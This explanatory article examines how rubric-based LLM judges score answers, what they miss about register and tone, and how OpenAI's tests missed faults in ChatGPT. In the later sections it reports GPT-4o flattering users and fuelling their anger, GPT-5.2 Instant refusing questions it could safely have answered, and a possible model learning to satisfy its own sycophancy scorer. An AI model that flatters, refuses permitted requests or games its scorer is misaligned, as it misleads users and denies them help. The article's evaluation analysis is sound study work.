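# What rubric-based LLM judges miss, and how their criteria are extended

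## What does a rubric-based judge look at?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate new text. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to evaluate a model's output, which may be its own. Developers use judges because models write far more than people have time to grade. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call LLM judging the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

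According to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), judges can compare two answers, give a single answer a numerical score, or critique an answer using a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which the judge scores an output. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, or rates the answer on a short scale. It reports only on these criteria, so an answer with a fault that none of them covers, often a fault of tone, can earn every point and still be unfit to send.

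*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where markers needed to turn an unspoken sense of good work into standards that others could apply consistently. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no propositions.

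Evaluators of language models face the same problem as markers when a question has no answer key. A program can check a sum against the right result or run code against tests, but it cannot check a letter or advice to a patient in these ways, because many different answers would be good, and most answers are good in some respects and poor in others. If a judge only gives such an answer 6 out of 10, the developer does not learn why it lost four points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) present rubrics as a middle way between exact checks and coarse overall preferences. They also found that judges of every size they tried were better at scoring the better of two health answers higher when they had a rubric, and that the smallest judges improved the most.

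Developers use the resulting score to compare models, by giving each model the same requests and averaging its scores. They also use it to train models, by making them more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well.

### One request, one rubric, one answer

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday and asks for help closing his bank account. The developer has a rubric of six criteria for this request, with weights that add up to 12. One possible reply, answer A, opens with a sentence of sympathy, explains plainly what to do and which documents the bank will need, and supplies a short letter that needs only the names filled in. Its layout is poor because the steps, documents and letter run together in one block of text, so the user has to search for the start of the letter.

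The software that runs the judge sends it the request, the answer and one criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes this same exchange. The judge returns true or false with a short rationale, and the software counts the criterion as unmet if it cannot read the reply. For answer A, the first criterion is whether the steps are correct, and the judge returns "met" with a sentence pointing to the steps. The software then makes a fresh call for the draft letter and continues down the list, so six criteria take six calls, or eighteen if the developer uses three judges.

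Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call for each criterion, although this costs more than one long call, because a model that rates several qualities at once tends to mix them up and let a good impression of one affect its ratings of the rest. Each call therefore asks a narrow question. The judge sees all of answer A every time, but when the criterion concerns the letter, the reply format only has room for a verdict on the letter and the reason for it. Rao and Callison-Burch require the reason so that people can audit the verdicts, though they warn that a model's explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

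The software then combines the verdicts. In the form that Gunjal and colleagues use, the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. For answer A:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
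| Correct steps | 3 | met | 3 |
| A usable draft letter | 3 | met | 3 |
| Documents needed | 2 | met | 2 |
| No risky advice | 2 | met | 2 |
| Condolence | 1 | met | 1 |
| Clear formatting | 1 | unmet | 0 |
| Total | 12 | | 11 |

The score is 11/12, or 0.92. Division by the total makes scores comparable between requests whose rubrics differ in length or weight.

Some developers let the judge weigh the rubric items instead of combining item scores with a formula. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their training experiments, but it doesn't record how the response did on each item.

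*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the software does add up points, an answer that misses a critical item can make up the loss on easier ones. A reply to the bereaved user that gave the wrong steps but met every other criterion would score 9/12, or 0.75. A reply that gave the right steps but left out the documents and the condolence would get the same score, even though the first reply could lead the user to do the wrong thing.

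Many rubrics also contain negative criteria, which describe a fault and take points away when the judge finds it. How much a fault lowers the score depends on the wording of the criteria and the scoring formula. If the developer rewrites "no risky advice", worth 2, as "gives risky advice", worth −2, and divides by the positive weights only, those weights add up to 10. Answer A earns 9 of them and scores 0.90, or 0.70 if it also gives risky advice. Gunjal and colleagues word every pitfall as something the answer avoids, as the original six criteria do, which gives scores of 0.92 and 0.75 instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that keeps the negative wording but credits an answer for each fault it does not commit, which also leads to 0.92 and 0.75. With either of these methods, the risky advice lowers the score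 by about 0.17 rather than 0.20.

Graded scales are the other common variation. If the judge could rate formatting as poor, fair or good, for 0, 0.5 or 1 point, a "fair" would raise answer A's score to 11.5/12, or 0.96. Finer scales are harder to apply consistently. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no item. It matched exactly 38 to 58% of the time on the four graded items, such as helpfulness and naturalness, though it was usually within one step. They caution that one yes-or-no item is not enough to show that such items are more reliable in general.

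### HealthBench

The best-known rubric of this kind belongs to HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how models answer health questions. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. HLTH (2025), a trade outlet, reported that the physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply.

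*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, describes the original benchmark's design. Each criterion has a text, a nonzero number of points from −10 to +10, and one of five labels (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following). A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including penalties, divided by the highest total it could have reached.

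Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, sending each criterion to GPT-4.1 in a separate request. It used 41,180 criteria, a median of 12 per summary. Of these, just over 6,000 were consensus criteria, and about three in ten described something the text should avoid.

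Penalties count in the numerator, so a bad reply can score below zero, and published accounts differ on how to handle this. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for individual conversations, and Hisada and colleagues limit only the model's average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. A model with one reply at −0.4 and another at 0.8 would average 0.2 by the first method and 0.4 by the second, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

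Rubrics written by experts can contain errors too. More than a third of the issues that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were defects in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that were desirable. Another rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them.

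### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A rubric score can mislead because the judge scores a listed criterion wrongly (a misapplied criterion) or because the list omits a quality or fault that matters to readers (a missing criterion). The two problems need different repairs. Mahmoud and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "verifier failure" (a verifier is their word for a judge) and "rubric-design limitations". Chen and colleagues likewise ask separately whether people have built a rubric well and whether judges apply it faithfully.

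Mahmoud and colleagues measured misapplication by comparing several judges with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of verdicts, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 61.9%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen gave credit that the panel refused. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of undeserved credit and found three kinds of error in roughly equal shares, each of which could occur in the bank example. A judge might credit "documents needed" when the answer names only one of several documents. It might credit "condolence" because the answer is gentle, although the answer never expresses sympathy. Or it might credit "a usable draft letter" when the answer discusses writing to the bank but contains no letter.

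Researchers can find such errors by having people apply the same criteria to the same answers. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for this purpose. Hisada and colleagues built a set of 997 agreed verdicts, and their best judge reached 0.85 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Two physicians working independently reached 0.76 with each other. The judge therefore did well, but the comparison favors it slightly because the physicians' differences had already been resolved in the agreed verdicts.

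None of these figures measures whether the rubric is missing a criterion, because the people and the judge work from the same list. A judge could match the physicians on all 997 verdicts while every answer contained a serious fault that the rubric left out. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, demonstrated the problem on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks by planting a single clinical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. The two versions most often tied. They concluded that the main limit was the rubrics' coverage.

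Coverage is how much of what matters to the intended readers is included in the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues make comprehensive coverage one of their four aims for a good rubric. Zheng and colleagues use the word differently, for the extent to which an answer meets the rubric's criteria. An answer can therefore have full coverage in Zheng and colleagues' sense even when the rubric leaves out most of what matters to readers.

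Nobody can calculate a rubric's coverage exactly, since that would take a complete list of what readers care about. The number of criteria is a rough guide at best. Zheng and colleagues chose 30 per case after a pilot in which shorter lists left out core content and much longer ones spread the evaluation over minor details. Farrow and colleagues count an average of 11.45 criteria per question in HealthBench but only 2.16 in HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as a later version for clinicians' queries, with 525 cases.

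Coverage also depends on who the readers are. Hisada and colleagues used two rubrics, one machine-translated and one adapted by physicians, to score replies to the Japanese version of a Brazilian Portuguese conversation about acute chest pain. The translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies met that criterion, although 48 told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan. One sound reply scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. The judge read the replies correctly, but the translated rubric had no item for 119.

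Of the 1,021 labeled criteria in the adapted benchmark, 442 concern completeness, 301 concern accuracy, and 75 concern communication quality. The bank-account rubric has a similar balance. Ten of its twelve points are for content and safety, and one is for layout. The remaining point, for expressing condolence, is the only one for how the answer treats a grieving person, and a single sentence can earn it.

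## How can an answer meet every criterion and still sound wrong?

Two terms help to describe what the bank-account rubric leaves out: register and tone.

A register is a variety of language defined by the situation it is used in and by the linguistic features that occur throughout it and serve a function in that situation (Biber and Conrad, 2012, *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres*). According to the University of Bamberg's *Register*, the situation includes the speaker's purpose, the relationship between speaker and hearer, the topic and the circumstances of production. A recipe, for example, gives orders ("add the flour") because the reader is cooking while reading. A contract repeats a party's full name because "he" might refer to either side.

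Tone is the attitude towards the reader that the wording conveys. Two letters from a bank can share a register and differ in tone. "We require the death certificate within 14 days" and "Please send us the death certificate when you are able to" are both formal business prose, but the first is brusque and the second is considerate.

### Answer B

Suppose a second model answers the same request as follows.

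> I am so deeply, truly sorry for the heartbreaking loss of your beloved father. You must be feeling completely overwhelmed right now, and that is perfectly okay. The good news is that closing his account is easier than you think! Here is your simple, stress-free roadmap.
>
> **Your steps**
> 1. Tell the bank that your father has died. It will freeze the account.
> 2. Send the documents listed below and ask for the bank's closure form.
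> 3. Return the form. The bank will pay the balance to whoever is entitled to deal with his estate.
>
> **Your documents**
> - the death certificate
> - your own identification
> - the will or a court's authorisation, if the bank asks for it
>
> **Your ready-to-send letter**
>
> Dear Sir or Madam, My father, (name), died on (date). Please tell me what you need in order to close his account, number (number). I enclose a copy of the death certificate. Yours faithfully, (your name)
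>
> Please do not use his card in the meantime. Requirements vary, so always check carefully with the bank before you send anything. In short: notify, send, close. You've got this, and your father would be so proud of you!

Answer B's steps are correct, its letter is usable, the documents are included, the advice is safe, the condolence is unmistakable and the layout is clear. The judge marks all six criteria as met and gives it 12/12. Answer A, which was plain and kind but badly laid out, scored 11/12.

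Different weights would not help. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1 whatever the weights are, and answer A stays below 1 as long as formatting has any weight. If the developer raised condolence from 1 point to 5 to reward kindness, answer A would get 15/16 and answer B 16/16.

Most of answer B's problems are in a few lines, and only one of those lines falls under a criterion about how the answer treats the user.

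| Words in answer B | Relevant criterion | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "so deeply, truly sorry for the heartbreaking loss of your beloved father" | Condolence (met) | A stranger piles up emotional words, and the user never said what the relationship was like |
| "You must be feeling completely overwhelmed" | None | The user asked about a bank account and said nothing about their feelings |
| "The good news is that closing his account is easier than you think!" | None | Cheerful sales talk, days after a death |
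| "your simple, stress-free roadmap" | None | An advertiser's phrase for a list of three steps |
| "In short: notify, send, close" | None | A slogan |
| "your father would be so proud of you!" | None | A claim to know a dead man's mind, offered as praise for paperwork |

The draft letter has none of these faults. It is short and formal, which suits a bank clerk who has to find an account. A single answer can therefore need two registers, so a general rubric item such as "uses a formal style" would fit the letter but not the words addressed to the user.

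### The same sentence in another situation

Every sentence in the table is grammatical and inoffensive in itself. Biber and Conrad point out in *Register, Genre, and Style* that "ok, see ya later" is an unsurprising way to end a conversation but almost inconceivable at the end of a textbook. Similarly, "The good news is that closing the account is easier than you think!" would suit a user who has been putting off cancelling a gym membership, and a friend might say "You've got this" before a driving test.

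The fault lies in how the words fit the situation, so a criterion that describes only the words will score some answers wrongly. If the developer bans "the good news is" everywhere, the gym answer unfairly loses a point, but if the developer allows it everywhere, answer B keeps its full score. A criterion can mention the situation ("suits a reader who has just lost a parent"), but then someone has to think of that situation in advance and know what suits it.

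In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) observe that a text can be correct in content and still seem unnatural because its language does not follow the patterns of its register. They measured how well seven open models adapt their language to a situation. They described a situation to the models, such as a creative-writing forum and a story idea, without specifying what kind of language to use. The registers were spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. A program counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, such as past-tense verbs and adjectives placed before nouns.

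They then compared 600 human texts with 600 model texts in each register using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In outline, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(H,H) + \bar{k}(M,M) - 2\,\bar{k}(H,M)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between the feature counts of two texts, $H$ stands for the human texts and $M$ for the model's. If the model's texts resemble the human ones as closely as each group resembles itself, the terms cancel and the result is near zero. Two samples of human texts gave values up to about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that in every register. The gap was especially wide for conversation, where the models wrote in a more informational and less involved way than people talk. Up to three human examples in the prompt brought no model within the human range.

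The ranking of the models changed between registers, and larger models were not consistently closer to human usage. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that writes news reports well will also write suitable condolence messages. The study measures distance from human usage, not whether readers mind that distance, and Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to human usage may still fail in other ways, such as by being factually wrong.

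### Acceptable parts, patronising whole

The last paragraph of answer B contains a caveat ("always check carefully with the bank before you send anything"), a summary ("notify, send, close") and a reassurance ("You've got this"). Any one of them could be welcome, since banks differ, a summary helps people who skim, and encouragement is kind. Together they are condescending, because the task has only three steps and the user is an adult who has just read them.

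Judging each criterion in a separate call does not catch this. If the rubric had items for an appropriate caveat, a brief summary and encouragement, the judge could correctly mark all three as met, and the most patronising answer would score highest. A weighted sum also can't account for three features being good individually but bad together, unless the rubric includes another item for the combination.

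A developer could write such an item for this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty ordinary features of an answer make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most are harmless, and nobody could check them all to find the few that aren't.

Linguists face a related problem when they describe registers. According to the University of Bamberg, researchers cannot reliably distinguish registers by the frequencies of single features, so they have to look at which features occur together. The linguist Douglas Biber, whose list of features Nieth and colleagues used, grouped the features into six dimensions by how they co-occur in texts. One dimension runs from involved language, as in a conversation, to informational language, as in a report.

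### Habits across thousands of answers

A single "You must be feeling completely overwhelmed" might not bother every user. It becomes a bigger problem when a company's software sends the same sentence to every bereaved customer, because customers compare replies and the sympathy begins to look like a form letter. A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this fault, because it depends on how often the sentence recurs across answers.

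Language models do have such habits, and *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) gives the fullest account of the grammatical ones. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts by people, including news, fiction, academic articles, blogs, speech and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, so that they could compare each model's continuation with the human author's second passage. After they removed refusals and unusable replies, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models.

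The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. Two of the Llama versions were base models, which only continue a text. The other two had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 of Biber's features in every passage. These are some of the rates for GPT-4o.

| Feature | Example | Rate relative to people |
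|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The bank freezes the account, *preventing further payments*" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he had two accounts* came as a surprise" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "*notification* of the bank" for "tell the bank" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "*care and compassion*" | 1.9 times |

All the example sentences are good English, but together these features make prose dense with information and heavy with nouns, even when the preceding human passage was casual speech. The Llama base models used the features at close to human rates and the tuned versions did not, so Reinhart and colleagues attributed the style largely to instruction tuning. They could not check this for GPT-4o because they had no access to an untuned version.

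Vocabulary showed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Someone who reads one of those outputs sees an ordinary, slightly literary word, but someone who reads ten GPT-4o outputs has about a 71% chance of seeing it in at least two, if the outputs are independent. Reinhart and colleagues add that many of these words would go unnoticed in a novel but stand out in a newspaper or academic article, so part of the problem is that the words don't suit the genre.

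They also tried to identify texts by source. One method, a form of logistic regression, adds up a separate contribution from each feature, much as a rubric score adds up its criteria. It distinguished the tuned models' writing from people's about as well as a method that also considers combinations of features, which was typically right 93 to 98% of the time. For the base models, logistic regression was right only about 75% of the time. So the style of tuned models largely shows in habits that a program can count one at a time. But the program needs many texts to establish a rate, and a high rate doesn't prove that readers object.

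These six models are now old, but Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched conversations, coding sessions and essays for constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. All nine models used rare word sequences more often than people did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for human or animal actions, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Most also strung more nouns together.

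Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat responses with film subtitles, their coding answers with posts from a question-and-answer site, and their essays with student essays. Only the student essays were written for the same assignments as the models' texts. They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, which suggests that plainer alternatives were available.

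The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and programming favours compressed language, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a reader can understand them. In a small experiment, they trained a model to turn event descriptions into sentences and penalised it for length. The model shifted towards the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and did the same with some constructions that were not in its training. But such habits can also fade. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

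Nieth and colleagues found the older habits again in their seven open models, which all used participial clauses and nominalizations more often than people in every register, except in the Qwen models' stories. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models produced the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 times in the large human corpus. *llm style*, an annotated bibliography by Reinhart, describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno in which nearly 90% of 20,000 stories from four models shared a small stock of names (such as Elias and Elara), settings (such as lighthouses) or jobs (such as clockmaker).

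The same bibliography reports that Mansfield and colleagues found significantly more approval and admiration in GPT-4o's writing than in people's, and flattened emotion in GPT-5's. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. A developer who wrote a criterion against gushing for GPT-4o might therefore need one against coldness for GPT-5.

The newest models have writing habits regular enough to identify them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the developer of the model that wrote a story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though it did much worse on other developers' models. A recognisable style need not be bad, and admired novelists have one, but a model's style appears in text written for many different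 people.

Models also carry their habits into text that people have drafted. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked to make only minimal edits to an essay still cut its pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased its adjectives by 40 to 87%. The paper interprets this as a move from personal experience towards impersonal, academic prose. A single eulogy with fewer uses of "I" and "he" may read well, but if thousands of families use the same model, their eulogies will start to resemble one another. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links the launch of ChatGPT to online writing becoming markedly less varied in complexity. This evidence is observational, but in the paper's experiments, texts that models had polished also became more alike while keeping their meaning.

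### Can a list describe quality?

A developer who has read answer B can add criteria about it. It is harder to say whether any list of criteria, however long, could replace a good reader. The philosopher Frank Sibley considered a version of this question.

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, separated two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can point out that a novel has many characters or that a painting uses pale colors. A person needs taste, which Sibley also calls perceptiveness, to see that a poem is tightly knit or that a picture lacks balance. He calls words such as "tightly knit" and "balanced" aesthetic terms.

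Aesthetic qualities depend on plainer ones. A vase is graceful because of its curves and proportions, and a small change to a curve can spoil it. Sibley claims that no rule lets us infer from a description of the curves that the vase is graceful. Any flat figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square, but there is no similar rule for "delicate". A vase that is pale, slender and gently curved may be delicate or insipid, and a person has to look at it to find out.

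Sibley also rejects the view that such features are enough unless something cancels them, the way a signed agreement is binding unless there was fraud. Even if someone assured us that the vase had no angular parts or anything else that usually spoils grace, we still could not conclude that it was graceful. As Jonker restates the position, even a full description of a work's non-aesthetic features cannot guarantee that an aesthetic description applies.

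Sibley concedes that conditions can rule out an aesthetic term, though they cannot establish that one applies. For example, a painting done entirely in pale tints cannot be garish.

"Patronising" is not an aesthetic term in Sibley's sense, but it behaves in much the same way. A reader who finds answer B patronising can point to the words responsible, but no list of words is enough to prove it, because the same caveat and the same encouragement would be fine elsewhere. Sibley's concession also applies here, since an answer that tells a bereaved person what they must be feeling is not tactful, whatever else it does. Criteria that name faults can therefore be decisive in a way that criteria for good features cannot, though they only catch the faults that someone has listed.

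The argument shows only that a set of simpler checks cannot guarantee the same verdict as detecting condescension directly. A developer may be content with features that accompany good tone most of the time. The developer can also make "The answer is not patronising" a criterion, but then the judge has to detect condescension directly, and the developer has to test whether it can.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes what happens when teachers grade work such as essays against criteria fixed in advance. Sometimes a piece of work strikes the grader as brilliant although it is not outstanding on the separate criteria, or does well on each criterion but is mediocre as a whole. The grader may also notice that the work's most important quality is one the criteria leave out.

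In that last case, the grader can follow the list and give a mark they believe is wrong, or count the unlisted quality and judge students by a standard nobody told them about. A grader marking answer B might be tempted instead to refuse the point for condolence, reasoning that such gushing does not count. That would bring the total closer to the grader's real opinion, but the grader would be misapplying one criterion to make up for the lack of another. Anyone who later checked the marks would think the grader had overlooked an obvious expression of sympathy.

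Sadler thinks graders should still use criteria, but should judge the work as a whole and draw on whichever criteria it calls for. He bases this on an analysis of how grading works, not on a count of how often the total and the grader's overall judgement disagree.

Defenders of rubrics have objected to such arguments. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) compared critics' claims with the empirical research. They found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and that many had a narrow idea of rubrics, assuming that teachers use them only for high-stakes tests and final grades. They recommend that researchers test the supposed limitations instead of deciding the matter by argument.

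One of the five main criticisms Panadero and Jonsson examined was that criteria and analytic assessment are inherently limited, which is close to Sadler's point. *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary for teachers from the Chartered College of Teaching, reports that they found little empirical support for any of the five, and that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve and not to give final marks. In *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) later looked at what successful classroom uses had in common. Teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students wrote something, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised.

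Much of this defence depends on a classroom setting. If a student follows the rubric and writes something like answer B, a teacher can say that it sounds insincere, and the student can fix it in another draft. When a developer uses a rubric to rank or train models, the total score is usually final, and often nobody reads the answer. Panadero and Jonsson say critics wrongly treat this kind of high-stakes use as the only one, but it is the usual one for LLM judges, so the objection to adding up separate marks still applies to them.

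Panadero and Jonsson reasonably ask for evidence in both settings. Sibley's argument shows that a perfect score on a list of simple checks cannot guarantee good tone, but not how often such a score will mislead, which will vary with the rubric and the kind of request. Farrow and colleagues' experiment with planted clinical errors is the type of test Panadero and Jonsson ask for, though it concerned facts, not tone.

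A list of criteria can still be useful. Suppose the developer adds a criterion worth 2 points, "does not tell the user how they feel". Answer A now scores 13/14, or 0.93, and answer B scores 12/14, or 0.86, so the better answer wins. But the developer could write that criterion only after reading answer B and disliking the line that breaks it. Another model could leave out that line, open with "Grief has no timetable, and neither should your paperwork," and still score 14/14 if the rest of its answer were sound.

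## What happened when faults of tone had no test?

OpenAI has published accounts of three faults in the way ChatGPT addressed its users. In April 2025 it flattered them, by early 2026 it was offering comfort they had not asked for, and over several versions it developed a habit of mentioning goblins. These cases involved whole test suites, the signals OpenAI uses to train its models, and trials with real users, so they are not evidence about rubric-based judges alone. They are relevant because a test suite, like a rubric, covers only the qualities someone decided to measure.

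### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. If the bereaved user had written that the bank was cheating them, such a model might have agreed and drafted a furious letter.

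OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release. It ran offline evaluations, using fixed sets of prompts to test subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly concerned with malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model.

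The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy. The A/B test was badly suited to finding it, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a user who enjoys flattery may well press thumbs up.

Some staff testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on a set of favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring real use, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring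 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that checks of this kind produce hundreds of signals. He argues that with so many measurements, developers can easily believe they have measured everything and give too little weight to what they missed. He also has some sympathy for the decision to release. New models often seem odd in ways that testers find hard to pin down, so a developer who held back every model that felt slightly off would release very few.

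OpenAI traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but in the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A single answer can fail in a similar way, when each part is acceptable but the whole is bad.

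OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a fault, but it had no test for it. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release checks. A developer can have the same problem with a rubric if a style guide forbids condescension but no criterion mentions it.

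The written rule was still of some use afterwards. Lambert reports that well-respected people in the field suspected OpenAI of making the model sycophantic on purpose, to keep users coming back. He disagrees, and praises the Model Spec because it let outsiders see what the company had intended.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

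The first results appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing published with the model. OpenAI had the models answer conversations representative of real use and scored each answer for sycophancy. The results on a fixed set of messages, chosen because they might draw out sycophancy, were as follows.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
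| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, the fast version of GPT-5 was also sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These drops are close to the 64% drop between the first two rows of the table, which suggests that the fixed set resembles real use reasonably well.

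However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. In its account, OpenAI does not explain how the scorer detects sycophancy, or whether it used the same scorer for training and testing. If the scorer was the same, the low scores partly reflect how well GPT-5 learned to meet that scorer's criteria, and the results would miss any kind of flattery that the scorer does not detect.

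Sycophancy is less prominent in several later cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no section on it. The addendum does cover emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT), which OpenAI had recently added to its standard safety tests. That test is not a substitute for one on sycophancy, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without the user becoming dependent on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has no heading for sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the new default models that ChatGPT received in August. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy under another name or without publishing the result.

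### The tone of GPT-5.2 Instant

GPT-5.2 Instant was a version of ChatGPT's most-used model until March 2026. Users complained that it was preachy and refused questions it could safely have answered. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the replacement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that the older model's tone could feel "cringe" because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. One of the model's stock phrases was "Stop. Take a breath."

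The announcement includes some of the older model's answers. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the model began by assuring them they were not broken. When another asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, it explained what it would not do before getting to the physics. The opening of the dating answer has the same fault as "You must be feeling completely overwhelmed" in answer B.

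OpenAI says that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) supports this. The card has no measure of tone, and the model that users had complained about scored slightly higher on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.4% | 54.1% |
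| HealthBench Hard | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.8% | 95.3% |

A developer who chose between the two models by HealthBench alone would have kept the older one. This does not show that the rubrics penalised a better tone, because the differences are small, every question is about health, and the new model's largest losses concerned the substance of its advice. For example, it scored 10.1 points lower on criteria about asking for more context before referring a user to a doctor or other service.

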